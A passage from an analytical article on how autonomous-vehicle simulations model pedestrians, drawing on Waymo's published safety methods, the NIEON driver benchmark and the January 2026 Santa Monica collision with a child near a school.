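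This method may miss some conflicts with pedestrians. In a hypothetical example from Schwall and colleagues, the software would have slowed for a person near a crosswalk, but the safety driver took over and kept going. If the car had slowed, the driver behind would have had to brake, so they use the example to show that the simulation needs a reaction model for that driver. But the pedestrian might also have responded, by starting to cross. Her recorded path stays on the pavement and does not overlap with the car's, so the simulation does not apply a reaction model to her.

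The published results do little to help check the pedestrian model. Over 6.1 million miles, Waymo counted 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones. A pedestrian or cyclist ran into the car in only three of these, one real and two simulated, and the car never struck a pedestrian or cyclist.

Kusano and colleagues describe a later test programme for emergencies that someone else causes. The team builds scenarios from crash data, road recordings and track tests, which use mannequins where a real person would be in danger. It can also change the recorded positions and speeds of other road users to make a conflict more likely. The car passes if, in each group of scenarios, it has at most as many collisions and serious injuries as NIEON, a model of an attentive human driver. Waymo has this model respond faster to pedestrians and cyclists than to vehicles, which makes the test harder to pass.

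The threshold for counting a collision is also stricter for child pedestrians, at a 1.5% risk of serious injury compared with 10% for adults.

The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, and Kusano and colleagues say that the programme is not meant to estimate a crash rate. In the risk sum, the programme provides evidence about $q_b$, while $p_b$ has to come from other methods. Scripted pedestrians and edited recordings may be good enough for this purpose, as long as their movements after the car reacts are believable. A safety case that used the same results to predict injuries per mile would need further evidence.

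Other companies have published some information, such as Baidu's results for *Apollo World*, which combine all road users. A more useful disclosure would show how often simulated pedestrians run, turn back, and accept gaps at each TTA, alongside the same figures for real pedestrians.

### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car queuing on the other side of the road and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone.

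Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car braked to under 6 mph before contact. It also says its own model predicts that a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The company does not say how it modelled the girl's path. The phrase suggests that it modelled her actual movements and had the human driver also approach at 17 mph. If both drivers braked at 8 metres per second squared, the difference between 6 and 14 mph means that the human started braking about a quarter of a second later.

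A range of plausible paths for the girl would be more informative than a single impact speed, because she had almost crossed in front of the car when it hit her. She came from the car's left, and it struck her near its right headlight. At a run of 3 metres per second, she would have covered another half metre in less than 0.2 seconds. If she had run slightly faster or slower, or hesitated briefly when she saw the car, it could have narrowly missed her or hit her closer to its centre.

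The assumption about the car's speed matters even more. With constant braking over the same distance, a car slows from 17 to 6 mph or stops completely from

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9 \text{ mph}$$

The speed limit was 15 mph in the adjoining school zone, which ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the crash site. A car travelling at that speed would have stopped before it reached her if it had begun braking at the same point.

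Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, makes a similar objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026). He argues that models like NIEON measure only the response once the child is visible, not whether a careful driver would already have slowed down outside a school. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) also notes that NIEON's path before the emergency manoeuvre is not fully described. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

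Simulation could test for this kind of caution, but only with pedestrians who behave as children do at that place and time. If every simulated pedestrian starts on the pavement, none will climb out of a car in a queue and run across the road, so this hazard adds nothing to the estimated risk. A citywide average for $p_b$ would also be misleading, because children run out between stopped cars far more often outside a school at half past eight than on most streets, and how fast a car should pass depends on that local frequency.
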